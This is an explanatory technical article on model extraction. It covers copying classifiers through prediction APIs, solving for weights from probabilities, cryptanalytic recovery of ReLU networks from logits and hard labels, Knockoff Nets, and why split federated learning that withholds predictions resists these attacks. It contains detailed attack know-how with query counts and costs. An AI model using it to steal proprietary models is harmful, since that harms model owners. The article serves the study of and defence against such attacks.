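# Model extraction from predictions, and why it fails when a split model withholds them

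## Background: predictions, copied models and split networks

In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model using only the inputs they send it and the outputs they get back. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Companies often keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the outputs through an API, an interface for other programs, usually charging per query. The attacker never sees the weights, but collects pairs of inputs and outputs and uses them to build a second model that behaves like the first.

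Model extraction has many names. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveyed more than a hundred papers and found "model stealing", "copy attack", "mimicking attack" and several other terms used for much the same thing. The model under attack is the victim model (elsewhere the target or the oracle), and the attacker's copy is the surrogate model (elsewhere the substitute or the clone). *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to the API itself, which exists to answer queries and so provides the answers an attacker needs to copy the model. Most services would defeat their purpose by withholding answers, but networks can be trained jointly, with the layers split between a client and a server, in a way that lets outsiders take part without receiving any answers.

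### Logits, probabilities and labels

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. If it is a neural network, it does so in layers: each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any size and any sign, so most classifiers put them through a function named softmax, which turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities:

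$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and a photograph gets the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. A second photograph gets the logits 4, 0 and 1, and its probabilities are 0.936, 0.017 and 0.047.

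A service that returns only the hard label, the name of the top-scoring class, returns "cat" for both photographs. The label omits that the first animal looked a good deal like a dog and that the runner-up for the second was the fox. An attacker training a surrogate therefore learns only which side of the boundary each photograph falls on, whereas probabilities would show where it lies relative to every class. To find out from labels how near the boundary is, the attacker has to send altered versions of the photograph until the label changes.

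Softmax also loses a little information. A constant added to every logit cancels out in the division, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. But the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities still gives the difference between their logits. For example, ln(0.665/0.245) is 1, up to rounding. Probabilities with enough decimal places are therefore nearly as useful as logits.

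"Prediction" can mean any of these outputs or, for a language model, generated text. A prediction query means sending the model an input and getting a prediction back. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank the possible outputs from least to most revealing: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all the probabilities, and the logits. They expect attacks to improve with more revealing outputs, but the size of the improvement varies from step to step. In one experiment, the victim was an image classifier with 1,000 classes, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the attacker queried it on about 130,000 images from the public ImageNet collection. A surrogate trained on all 1,000 probabilities had the right class among its top five guesses 82.71% of the time. The figure was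 82.97% when the attacker saw only the five largest probabilities, so hiding the other 995 did not make the surrogate less accurate.

### What counts as a copy

The most literal goal, recovering the very same weights, is out of reach for anyone who sees only inputs and outputs. In networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out, and no output changes. Many different sets of weights compute the same function. Jagielski and colleagues therefore define three aims that an attacker could actually have:

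- Functional equivalence: the surrogate gives the same output as the victim on every possible input.
- Fidelity: the surrogate agrees with the victim as often as possible on inputs from some chosen distribution. The usual measure is the share of test inputs on which the two name the same top class.
- Accuracy: the surrogate is right as often as possible, whatever the victim would have said.

Fidelity and accuracy can differ when the victim makes mistakes. If the victim classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, a surrogate that reproduces all of its answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A surrogate that classifies all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. An attacker who wants a working product without paying to train one cares about accuracy. Fidelity matters more to an attacker who plans a further attack on the victim, such as finding slightly altered images that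 it will misclassify. The attacker can search for these images using the surrogate, and they are more likely to fool the victim too if the two models make the same mistakes.

Functional equivalence is the hardest of the three goals and, in the worst case, infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues prove that part of the behaviour of some small two-layer networks appears only in a region of the input space so tiny that finding it takes exponentially many queries, even when every answer contains the full logits. Most attackers settle for fidelity or accuracy and train the surrogate on the victim's outputs, a form of distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs).

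Training limits how closely a surrogate can match its victim, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the exact training set-up of a victim that classified small pictures of clothing, but the surrogates agreed with the victim on only 93.4% of test images. Matching the victim's random choices raised this to 93.7%, and the remaining disagreement came from tiny irregularities in how graphics chips calculate. On inputs made of random noise, agreement was around 60%. The researchers conclude that training is the wrong tool for near-perfect fidelity. That seems right for inputs far from the training data, but fidelity can exceed 93% on other tasks. In the same paper, a surrogate of a house-number classifier reached 97.6% fidelity after 4,000 queries. That victim was right 97.4% of the time, and two models that are nearly always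 right rarely disagree.

### What the attacker starts with

Attackers usually have more than queries to work with. They may also know the victim's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), perhaps because the owner adapted a well-known public model. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) summarizes earlier findings that a surrogate with a different architecture can work, but that using the victim's architecture raises fidelity.

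Data tends to matter more. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attackers who have only random noise, attackers with a related dataset whose classes differ from the victim's, and attackers who hold some of the actual training data. Another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues suggests that these differences have a large effect. The victim classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 95.75% accuracy. An attacker who made 250 queries and trained only on the answers got a surrogate with 53.35% accuracy. Adding the rest of the training images, unlabelled, raised this to 87.98%, which is better than the first method achieved with 4,000 queries. Few real attackers would have the victim's own training images, so most should expect a smaller gain. Still, the experiment shows that good data can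 replace many queries, and restricting queries does not limit the data an attacker already has.

### Joint training: whole models and split ones

Some models learn from data that its owners are unwilling or not allowed to pool, such as patient records in different hospitals. Federated learning is the best-known way to train them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed a version with mobile phones in mind. Each round, a server picks some of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current model. Each client trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the result, and the server averages the results. The data stays with the clients, but every client that takes part receives the complete model, including its weights, and so doesn't need an extraction attack to copy it. Li and colleagues point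 to free-riders, who join without contributing anything and download the latest model.

Split learning divides a network at a point called the cut, with the first layers on the client and the rest on the server, so neither side ever holds the other's layers. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) describe its basic form in *Split learning for health*. The original motive had as much to do with reducing the clients' computation as with secrecy. Vepakomma and colleagues report a comparison with 100 clients in which each client used 0.15 teraflops for split learning and 29.4 for federated learning. In basic split learning, however, the clients have to take turns. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) removed this limitation by letting all clients work in parallel and averaging their layers as in federated learning. The result is split federated learning, or SFL. *Benchmark Evaluation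 of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) still lists SplitFed among the split methods for medical imaging.

### One training step in split federated learning

In the example of the first photograph, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the network has eleven layers. The main design choice in such a system is N, the number of layers the server keeps. Here N is 5, so the client has six.

The client runs the photograph through its six layers and sends the output, a long vector of numbers called the activation, to the server along with the true label, "cat". The server runs the activation through the remaining five layers to get the logits, then applies softmax to get a probability of 0.665 for cat. Next it computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the prediction was. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, here −ln 0.665, or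 about 0.41. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. The server then works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to calculate how much each of its weights contributed, and adjusts them to reduce the loss.

The server's backward calculation ends at the cut with a gradient, which gives, for each number in the activation, how fast the loss would rise if that number grew. The server sends this gradient to the client, which uses it to continue the calculation through its own six layers and adjust them. Once all clients have finished their share of the round, they send their parts of the model to a separate machine, which Thapa and colleagues call the fed server. It averages these parts, giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends the average back to every client.

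That makes four kinds of message. Thapa and colleagues assume encrypted connections, so that only sender and receiver can read each one.

| Message | Sender | Receiver | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current client part (weights) | Fed server | Every client | Start of each round |
| Activation and true label | Client | Main server | Every training step |
| Gradient of the loss with respect to the activation | Main server | The client that sent the activation | Every training step |
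| Updated client part (weights) | Client | Fed server | End of each round |

Thapa and colleagues describe two versions. In SFLV1, the main server trains a copy of the server part for each client and then averages the copies. In SFLV2, it updates a single server part client by client. The messages are the same in both. Li and colleagues build on SFLV2 but let one server do the averaging as well. This changes what the server can learn about the clients but gives the clients no new information.

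No row of the table contains a prediction. The server does compute one at every step, as *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (2023) also sets out in its account of the procedure, but only to compare it with the label and obtain the loss. The client has no use for it during training, since the gradient is all it needs to improve its own layers. So the owner of the server can withhold logits, probabilities and hard labels alike, and training goes on exactly as before. (This assumes that clients hand over their labels and that nobody has yet asked the finished model for an answer.)

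A client training a split network receives only the first layers and a stream of gradients, whereas in federated learning it receives the whole model. Splitting can reduce accuracy, though it doesn't always. With five clients, Thapa and colleagues got 79.0% and 79.2% from the two SFL versions on pictures of skin lesions, slightly more than the 77.5% from federated learning. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, the SFL versions reached 62.6% and 63.8%, against 69.4% for federated learning. One larger network that federated learning could train on CIFAR-10 failed to converge when split.

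In exchange, SFL offers privacy for the model. Thapa and colleagues state that clients cannot infer the weights of the server part because they receive only gradients from it. They argue this from the design and did not try an attack. They make a similar argument about a curious server trying to infer the client part, which they say has too many unknown weights if the layers are large enough. They concede that a small client part may be at risk, and by the same logic a small server part may be too. They also assume that clients behave honestly during training.

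A client trying to copy the model does not have to follow the training protocol. It already has the exact weights of every layer up to the cut, so it is missing only the N layers on the server. It can send the server made-up activations with false labels and keep every gradient that comes back. It may also have useful data. The question is whether it can still copy the server's layers if predictions never leave the server.

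## Solving for a model's weights from its probabilities

An attacker who sees the probabilities from one of the simplest models can solve for its weights directly instead of training a surrogate. Each answer gives an equation with the weights as unknowns, and the attacker can solve for them after collecting enough equations. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to models on Amazon's machine-learning service. They used a different method to copy models on BigML, a company that trains models on its customers' data and lets those customers charge other people for predictions. At the time, Amazon, BigML, Google and Microsoft all returned high-precision probabilities along with the label. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and warned the companies in February 2016.

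### Three queries, three unknowns

Logistic regression is one of the oldest and commonest ways to sort inputs into two classes. The model multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in the input $x$ by a weight, adds up the products (written $w \cdot x$), adds a constant $b$ known as the bias, and turns the sum into a probability for the positive class:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Rearranging gives

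$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which anyone who knows $p$ can calculate. The right-hand side is linear in the $d + 1$ unknowns, which are the bias and one weight per input number. So $d + 1$ queries are enough, provided that none of the resulting equations follows from the others.

Suppose a model takes two inputs and has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and bias $b = 0.5$. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the bias and sends three queries.

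| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | $b = 0.498$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | $w_1 + b = 2.498$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | $w_2 + b = -0.498$ |

Subtracting the top equation from the other two gives $w_1 = 2.000$ and $w_2 = -0.996$. The small errors arise because the probabilities have only three decimal places. No query depends on the answer to another, so the attacker can send them all in one batch. The number of queries also doesn't depend on the size of the training set. A customer could have a service train a model on millions of records, buy $d + 1$ predictions, and compute the rest without paying.

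If the service returns only hard labels, the answers to the same three queries are "positive", "positive" and "negative", and the equations become the inequalities $b > 0$, $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b < 0$. The true weights satisfy them, but so do $w = (0, -2)$ and $b = 1$, which give a model whose output doesn't depend on its first input. Even the labels of all possible inputs would not determine the weights. Doubling all the numbers, to $w = (4, -2)$ and $b = 1$, changes no label, though it raises the probability at (1, 0) from 0.924 to 0.993.

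Labels do show where the decision boundary lies, the set of inputs at which the model switches from one class to the other. Since (0, 0) is positive and (0, 1) is negative, the boundary crosses the line between them, and the attacker can find the crossing by repeatedly testing the midpoint and halving the interval. The crossing is at (0, 0.5), where the log-odds are zero, so $0.5w_2 + b = 0$, or $w_2 = -2b$. A search between (0, 0) and (−1, 0) finds another crossing at (−0.25, 0), which gives $w_1 = 4b$. Any positive $b$ then yields a surrogate that agrees with the victim on every label. Lowd and Meek published an attack of this kind in 2005. Its drawback is that it needs many queries, about ten to locate one crossing to the nearest thousandth.

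### What the attacks cost in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues first tried equation solving on their own computers. Extracting a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The surrogates predicted the same class as the original models on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. Such an attack would have cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand predictions.

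With more than two classes the model has a set of weights for each class, and softmax combines the scores. The researchers treated the result as a non-linear system and solved it numerically, by adjusting the surrogate's weights until its probabilities fitted the answers. A five-class model with 530 unknowns took 530 queries for a perfect match on the test inputs, and half as many gave 99.96% agreement. (The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is again linear in the weights, so softmax models should need even fewer.)

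The same numerical method worked on neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, though less reliably, because the search can settle on weights that fit fairly well but are wrong. One network had 2,225 unknowns. The surrogate matched it on 98.17% of test inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125 queries.

On Amazon, extracting a model that recognized handwritten digits from 64 pixels took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. The model had ten classes with 65 unknowns each, so the attack used one query per unknown. Extracting a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries, mainly because the attackers first had to find the edges of the bins into which Amazon sorted numerical inputs before applying the weights. Both copies matched the original models on all tested inputs.

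BigML's paid models were decision trees, for which equation solving does not work. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a size is above 40 or a colour is red, until it reaches a leaf with a fixed label and confidence score. The score does not vary smoothly with the input, but if it has enough decimal places, it often identifies the leaf. The attacker changes one input value at a time and notes when the score changes, which reveals the tests one by one. BigML also answered queries with missing values, using the point in the tree where the next test needed a missing value. For a large tree trained on tax data, this feature cut the attack from 101,057 queries to 29,609. In an attack on the online service, the researchers copied a tree for credit decisions with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes.

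Tramèr and colleagues also used a surrogate to reconstruct faces from a softmax model that recognized 40 people. Earlier work implied that doing this through the API would take around 800,000 queries. They instead used 41,216 queries to build an approximate surrogate, then reconstructed all 40 faces from it offline. The reconstructions looked the same as those made from the real model.

The obvious defence is to stop returning probabilities. The researchers measured how much harder this would make extraction. They attacked the same kinds of model using only labels, either by searching for the decision boundary or by repeatedly retraining a surrogate. Their figures are averages over several data sets.

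| Victim model | Queries with probabilities | Queries with hard labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Softmax regression, three or more classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 |

Agreement was perfect or above 99.9% in every case except the neural network when the attacker saw only labels, where it was about 99%. The researchers doubted that attacking this network would save money over paying for predictions. An attacker trying to get past a spam filter or an intrusion detector might still think it worth the price.

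Rounding the probabilities helped much less. BigML already returned only five decimal places, and rounding to five or four places had no effect on the attack against softmax regressions. Rounding to three or two places weakened the attack, but it remained far better than any attack using labels alone. In the worked example, two places would give the attacker $w = (1.95, -0.98)$ and $b = 0.49$, which is close enough for most purposes. Rounding protected some decision trees better, because many leaves shared the same score after rounding to three or four places.

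### Deep networks with full outputs

In a network with several hidden layers, the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, which makes solving for all of them at once infeasible. Cryptographers found a way to recover the weights one layer at a time. They noticed that a ReLU network, like a block cipher (the standard tool for encrypting data), alternates secret linear steps with public non-linear ones. Recovering the weights by choosing inputs is therefore much like recovering a secret key by choosing messages to encrypt.

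The attack relies on the corner in the ReLU function. Consider a network with one input, one hidden unit and the output $3\max(0,\, 2x - 1) + 1$. The output stays at 1 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who can measure the output precisely sees the slope change at 0.5 and concludes that the unit's weight times $x$ plus its bias is zero there, so the bias must be −0.5 times the weight. The output rises to the right of the corner, so the unit is active on that side. The slope of 6 is the product of the weights into and out of the unit.

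A real network has many inputs and many such corners. At each corner, the attacker measures how the slope changes in every direction, which gives the weights of the unit responsible, up to a scale factor. Once the attacker knows the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs, treat them as the inputs to the second layer, and repeat the process through the rest of the network.

The scale factor can be positive or negative, and an attacker who gets the sign wrong confuses the unit's active side with its inactive one. A 2020 attack found the signs essentially by trial and error, which takes twice as long with each additional unit. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a method that runs in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the network's size. The paper demonstrated the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers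 of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. These attacks assume logits with 64-bit precision, or about 16 significant digits, which is far more than most services have reason to return.

### Following the decision boundary

Hard labels reveal no slopes. If an input crosses a corner inside the region that the network labels "cat", the label stays "cat" and the attacker doesn't notice the crossing. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack to recover ReLU networks from labels, but the attack again required guessing the signs. A layer of 256 units has $2^{256}$ possible combinations of signs, more than any computer could test.

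In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) showed that the shape of the decision boundary contains the missing information. The boundary is flat wherever no unit switches on or off, because the network is linear there, and it usually bends where it meets a surface on which a unit switches.

For example, suppose a network with two inputs and two hidden units answers "cat" whenever $\max(0, x_2) - \max(0, x_1 - 1)$ is greater than 2. For $x_1$ below 1, the boundary is the horizontal line $x_2 = 2$, and beyond that it climbs at 45 degrees. It bends at (1, 2), where the unit computing $\max(0, x_1 - 1)$ switches on. This bend gives the attacker one point on the line $x_1 = 1$. A second bend caused by the same unit, perhaps on the boundary between a different pair of classes, would give another point,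 and two points determine the line.

With more inputs the procedure is the same, but every step takes longer:

1. Choose two random inputs with different labels and search between them for a point on the boundary.
2. Move along the boundary until it veers away from a straight course, which marks a bend.
3. Measure the tilt of the boundary on both sides of the bend, with a separate search for each input number.
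4. Calculate the edge where the two flat pieces meet. This edge lies in the unit's switching surface but has one dimension too few to determine it.
5. Find other bends that fit the same unit, and combine their edges into the full surface. This gives the unit's weights up to scale and sign.
6. Walk along the boundary in both directions from the bend until a unit in a later layer switches. This usually happens sooner on the active side, because the unit is passing on its changes there. Repeat at many bends and take a majority vote on the sign.

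Carlini and colleagues report recovering all 935,370 weights and biases of a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, but an outsider could not have carried out the attack as they ran it. They calculated the tilt of the boundary from the victim's own weights instead of measuring it with queries. When they attacked a layer, they assumed a perfect copy of all the layers before it. They also skipped sorting the bends by unit, which would have meant comparing about a million bends with one another and would have taken weeks. They describe the result as a proof of concept. It supports the claim that labels contain enough information to recover the weights, but it is little help in estimating how many queries a real attacker would need.

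Whether the method runs in polynomial time depends on the network. It needs bends from every unit, and a unit that is active for every input the attacker tries never causes one. Carlini and colleagues considered failures of this kind unlikely in normally trained networks, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that in the deeper layers of trained networks, finding inputs where some units switch takes exponentially many queries. Units that are always off can be ignored because they contribute nothing. An always-active unit affects everything after it, so leaving out its weights introduces errors that stop the attack. Ito and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that a ReLU that never switches off passes its number on unchanged. The unit's weights therefore merge with those of the next layer, and the attacker can infer their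 combined effect from bends that the next layer causes.

### The first complete attack, and its price

In September 2026 the same group published *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), which presents what they believe is the first complete hard-label attack on trained deep ReLU networks using only queries. (Carlini's group had added a complete attack to a later version of its paper, but on an artificial network with weights constructed to make the signs easy to find.) The new method finds the signs by comparing each unit's weights with the tilt of the boundary on either side of its bends, instead of walking along the boundary. On the active side the unit itself contributes to the tilt, so the alignment between the weights and the tilt varies more over many bends. This comparison requires no further queries. In a separate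 test with 50 bends per unit and error-free data, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right, and the old one got 337.

The victims in the complete attack were four networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Two classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and two classified pictures of clothing. The attack recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never active. The surrogates gave the same label as their victims on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. Because these inputs were not pictures, the figures do not measure agreement on the networks' actual task. Noise is still a demanding test, since the trained surrogates of Jagielski and colleagues agreed with their victim on only around 60% of it. None of the four networks had an always-active unit, so the remedy for such units remains untested in a complete attack.

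The attack took about $2^{32.3}$ (5.3 billion) queries for each network with four hidden layers and about $2^{36.6}$ (106 billion) for each one with six. At Amazon's 2016 price of one hundredth of a cent per prediction, that would cost about 530,000 dollars for each smaller network and more than ten million for each larger one. The smaller networks have about 13,500 weights and biases, so the attack used almost 400,000 queries per weight or bias. Tramèr and colleagues, who had probabilities, needed about five per weight or bias for their small neural network.

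Nearly all the queries went into collecting bends, at about 265,000 per bend. Most of those must have gone into measuring the tilt, which takes a search for each of the 784 pixels on both sides of the bend. Larger pictures would require more queries per bend, and deeper networks require more bends. For four hidden layers, 20,000 bends were enough, but Ito and colleagues collected 400,000 for six. Errors in the early layers also carry over into the later ones. These are the main reasons the victim networks are still so small.

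The attack is also limited to networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, a design that does poorly on photographs. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was right only 52% of the time. The attacker must be able to send any numbers as input, in extremely fine steps, which an API that accepts only ordinary image files would not allow. The attacker must also know the number and width of the layers, although *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) tries to remove that requirement.

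Exact recovery from labels is therefore not currently a practical threat to commercial models. Attacks on the last layer of language models have shown that exact recovery from richer outputs can be a practical threat, even when it recovers only part of a large model. An attacker who will accept an approximate copy can train one with far fewer queries.

Extraction from coarser outputs has so far taken more work, from 20 times as much for a small neural network to many thousands of times as much for exact copies of deep networks. Each label still rules out some weights, but a query that returns no prediction rules out none. If the model in the worked example had returned nothing for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), every choice of $w$ and $b$ would still be possible, and more unanswered queries would not help. A client in split federated learning also receives no predictions, but it does receive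 gradients, which depend on the server's weights too.

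## Knockoff Nets: copying an image classifier from its probabilities

To train an approximate copy of the victim's model on its answers, an attacker first needs enough inputs to send. A company that classifies birds has thousands of labelled bird photographs that an outsider lacks, and the outsider may not even know that the classes are birds. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) showed that photographs collected for different purposes can be enough.

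The attacker in "Knockoff Nets" sends images to a classifier and gets back the full list of probabilities, but doesn't know its architecture, its training data or what the classes mean. The attacker wants a copy that is accurate on the classifier's own task. In the version published in 2019, Orekondy and colleagues report that the approach of Tramèr and colleagues produced copies of such networks that were no better than guessing.

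### From a pool of photographs to a surrogate

The attack has five steps:

1. Choose a large pool of images. The researchers used either the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, in 1,000 categories, or 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, a public collection gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr.
2. Pick images from the pool and send them to the victim. The main experiments used 60,000 queries.
3. Store each image together with the probabilities that came back.
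4. Take a network that somebody has already trained on ImageNet, and give it one output for each of the victim's classes.
5. Train this network on the stored pairs until its probabilities resemble the victim's.

In the simplest version, the attacker picks images at random, so many of them fit none of the victim's classes. A bird classifier, for example, spreads its probabilities for a photograph of a lorry over various species of bird. Such pairs of images and probabilities can still be useful, probably because the victim processes the lorry with the same layers it uses for birds. If the lorry's colours and edges raise the probability of one species and lower that of another, the surrogate can learn the same associations.

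### What one answer teaches the surrogate

Suppose the victim returns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for an image. The surrogate computes logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the same image, and softmax turns them into probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the two lists:

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

For a given $p$, this is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. By the definition of softmax, $\ln q_i$ is $z_i$ minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. Since the $p_i$ add up to one, the loss is therefore

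$$L = -\sum_i p_i z_i + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

The gradient at the surrogate's logits is the surrogate's probabilities minus the victim's. Training lowers the logits where this difference is positive and raises those where it is negative.

Suppose the victim returns $p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$ and the surrogate gives $q = (0.40, 0.40, 0.20)$. The gradient is $(-0.30, 0.20, 0.10)$, so a training step raises the first logit and lowers the other two. If the victim returns only the hard label, the attacker has to replace $p$ with $(1, 0, 0)$, and the gradient becomes $(-0.60, 0.40, 0.20)$. This is exactly twice the previous gradient, so in this case both kinds of answer push the surrogate in the same direction.

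The soft and hard labels have different effects later in training. Once the surrogate's probabilities reach $(0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$, the gradient from the soft label is zero and the surrogate has nothing more to learn from this image. The hard label still gives $(-0.30, 0.20, 0.10)$, which pushes the surrogate's top probability above the victim's. If the surrogate instead reaches $(0.70, 0.05, 0.25)$, it has the right value for the top class but the other two in the wrong order. The soft label gives $(0, -0.15, 0.15)$, which corrects the order. The hard label gives $(-0.30, 0.05, 0.25)$, which lowers the scores of both other classes and contains no information about which should come second. An attacker with only hard labels has to learn the order from the labels of many similar images.

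Either way, the gradient depends on the victim's answer, $p$. The attacker can always calculate $q$, but can't calculate $q - p$ without $p$. A split model that returns no predictions therefore blocks this attack. The attacker could instead train on correct labels for their own images, but that would be ordinary training and would copy nothing from the victim.

### How good the copies were

Orekondy and colleagues trained four victims, each starting from a ResNet-34 (a common 34-layer network) already trained on ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of the victims and of surrogates that learned from 60,000 ImageNet pictures. "Adaptive" means that earlier answers guided the choice of queries.

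| Victim's task | Classes | Classes also in ImageNet | Victim | Surrogate, random queries | Surrogate, adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech256) | 256 | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Bird species | 200 | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

With random queries, the surrogates reached between 82% and 96% of their victims' accuracy. Using OpenImages instead of ImageNet changed these ratios by at most four percentage points, so the exact pool mattered little as long as it was large and varied. The researchers also queried the bird classifier with its own training images, of which there were about 6,000. That surrogate reached 70.3% accuracy, only slightly more than the 68.0% from 60,000 random ImageNet pictures. On everyday objects, a surrogate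 that learned from the victim's training images reached 82.6% and beat the victim. The researchers attributed this to the soft labels, which discourage a network from becoming too certain about individual examples.

The result for eye disease is weaker than the 82% ratio suggests. The test set has five classes of equal size, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The victim beats guessing by 38.1 percentage points and the surrogate by 27.7, which is 73% as much.

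The attacker didn't need to know the victim's architecture. Results were similar when the victim was a ResNet-34 and the surrogate a VGG-16, an older 16-layer design, or the other way round. Larger surrogates tended to do better, and AlexNet, which is small and dated, did worst. Ordinary distillation is usually meant to produce a smaller model, but an attacker has no reason to keep the surrogate small.

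The researchers also attacked a commercial service that returns characteristics of faces, with a confidence for each. The service returns nothing useful for a picture without a face, so they queried it with two collections of faces, one of celebrities and one cropped from OpenImages. They had no access to the service's test data, so they built test sets from its answers to about 5,000 images, which they checked by hand. The surrogates reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy, and the more varied OpenImages faces gave 82% on both test sets. The queries cost $30, which would buy 15,000 to 30,000 answers at the usual price of one or two dollars per thousand. Since the test labels came from the service, the experiment comes closer to measuring fidelity to the service than independent accuracy.

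### Letting the answers guide the queries

Random queries are wasteful if most of the pool is irrelevant. The adaptive version of the attack favours the kinds of image that have been useful so far. It relies on labels that the pool already has, such as ImageNet's categories, arranged in a tree from broad groups to narrow ones. Each category has a score $H$, and softmax turns the scores into the probability $\pi$ of picking each category. After each query, the attacker calculates a reward $r$ from the victim's answer and updates the score of the chosen category:

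$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(r - \bar r)(1 - \pi)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of recent rewards, and $\alpha$ is a step size that starts at 1 and shrinks each time the same category comes up. Suppose the attacker picks a category for the first time, with probability 0.25, and gets a reward of 0.8 when the recent average is 0.5. The category's score rises by 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.225, so the attacker will pick it more often.

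Orekondy and colleagues tried three rewards, separately and added together. The first was the victim's certainty, measured as the gap between its two largest probabilities, which would be 0.50 for the prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The second favoured classes that had been rare in recent predictions, and the third was the surrogate's loss, which is high where its predictions still differ from the victim's. Choosing images with uncertain predictions, a common way to select examples for human labelling, worked poorly here because those images were mostly irrelevant to the victim's task.

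Adaptive queries helped most when the attacker's pool of 2.2 million pictures included the victim's training images. With that pool, 10,000 adaptive queries to the bird classifier worked as well as 60,000 random ones. The gains were modest when the attacker had only ImageNet or OpenImages. Knockoff Nets describes the method as improving accuracy for every victim, but its own figures show that accuracy on eye disease fell from 47.7% to 44.6% with ImageNet. That victim was confident about every image, so its certainty gave the attacker little help in choosing queries.

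The pool was more closely related to the task than the 1% overlap for birds suggests. Few of ImageNet's labels exactly match the victim's 200 species, but ImageNet has many pictures of birds, and the attack favoured its goldfinches, house finches and juncos.

### Returning less than the full probabilities

The experiments so far assume that the service returns a probability for every class. Orekondy and colleagues repeated the attack on the classifier of everyday objects with less detailed answers. When the probabilities were rounded to two decimal places, the surrogate kept 99% of the accuracy it had with full answers. It kept 96% with only the top five probabilities, 91% with the top two, and between 76% and 84% with only the hard label, depending on the number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues also found that the smaller probabilities add little.

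Copies trained on hard labels can do much better than that on easier tasks. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) copied three classifiers from hard labels alone. They sent each victim about 3.4 million images from ImageNet and other public collections and trained the copy on the returned labels. They also trained two networks on a smaller set of images from each victim's own field, one with the victim's labels and the other with the correct labels.

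| Victim's task | Classes | Victim | Public images, victim's labels | Images from the field, victim's labels | Images from the field, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 82.5% |
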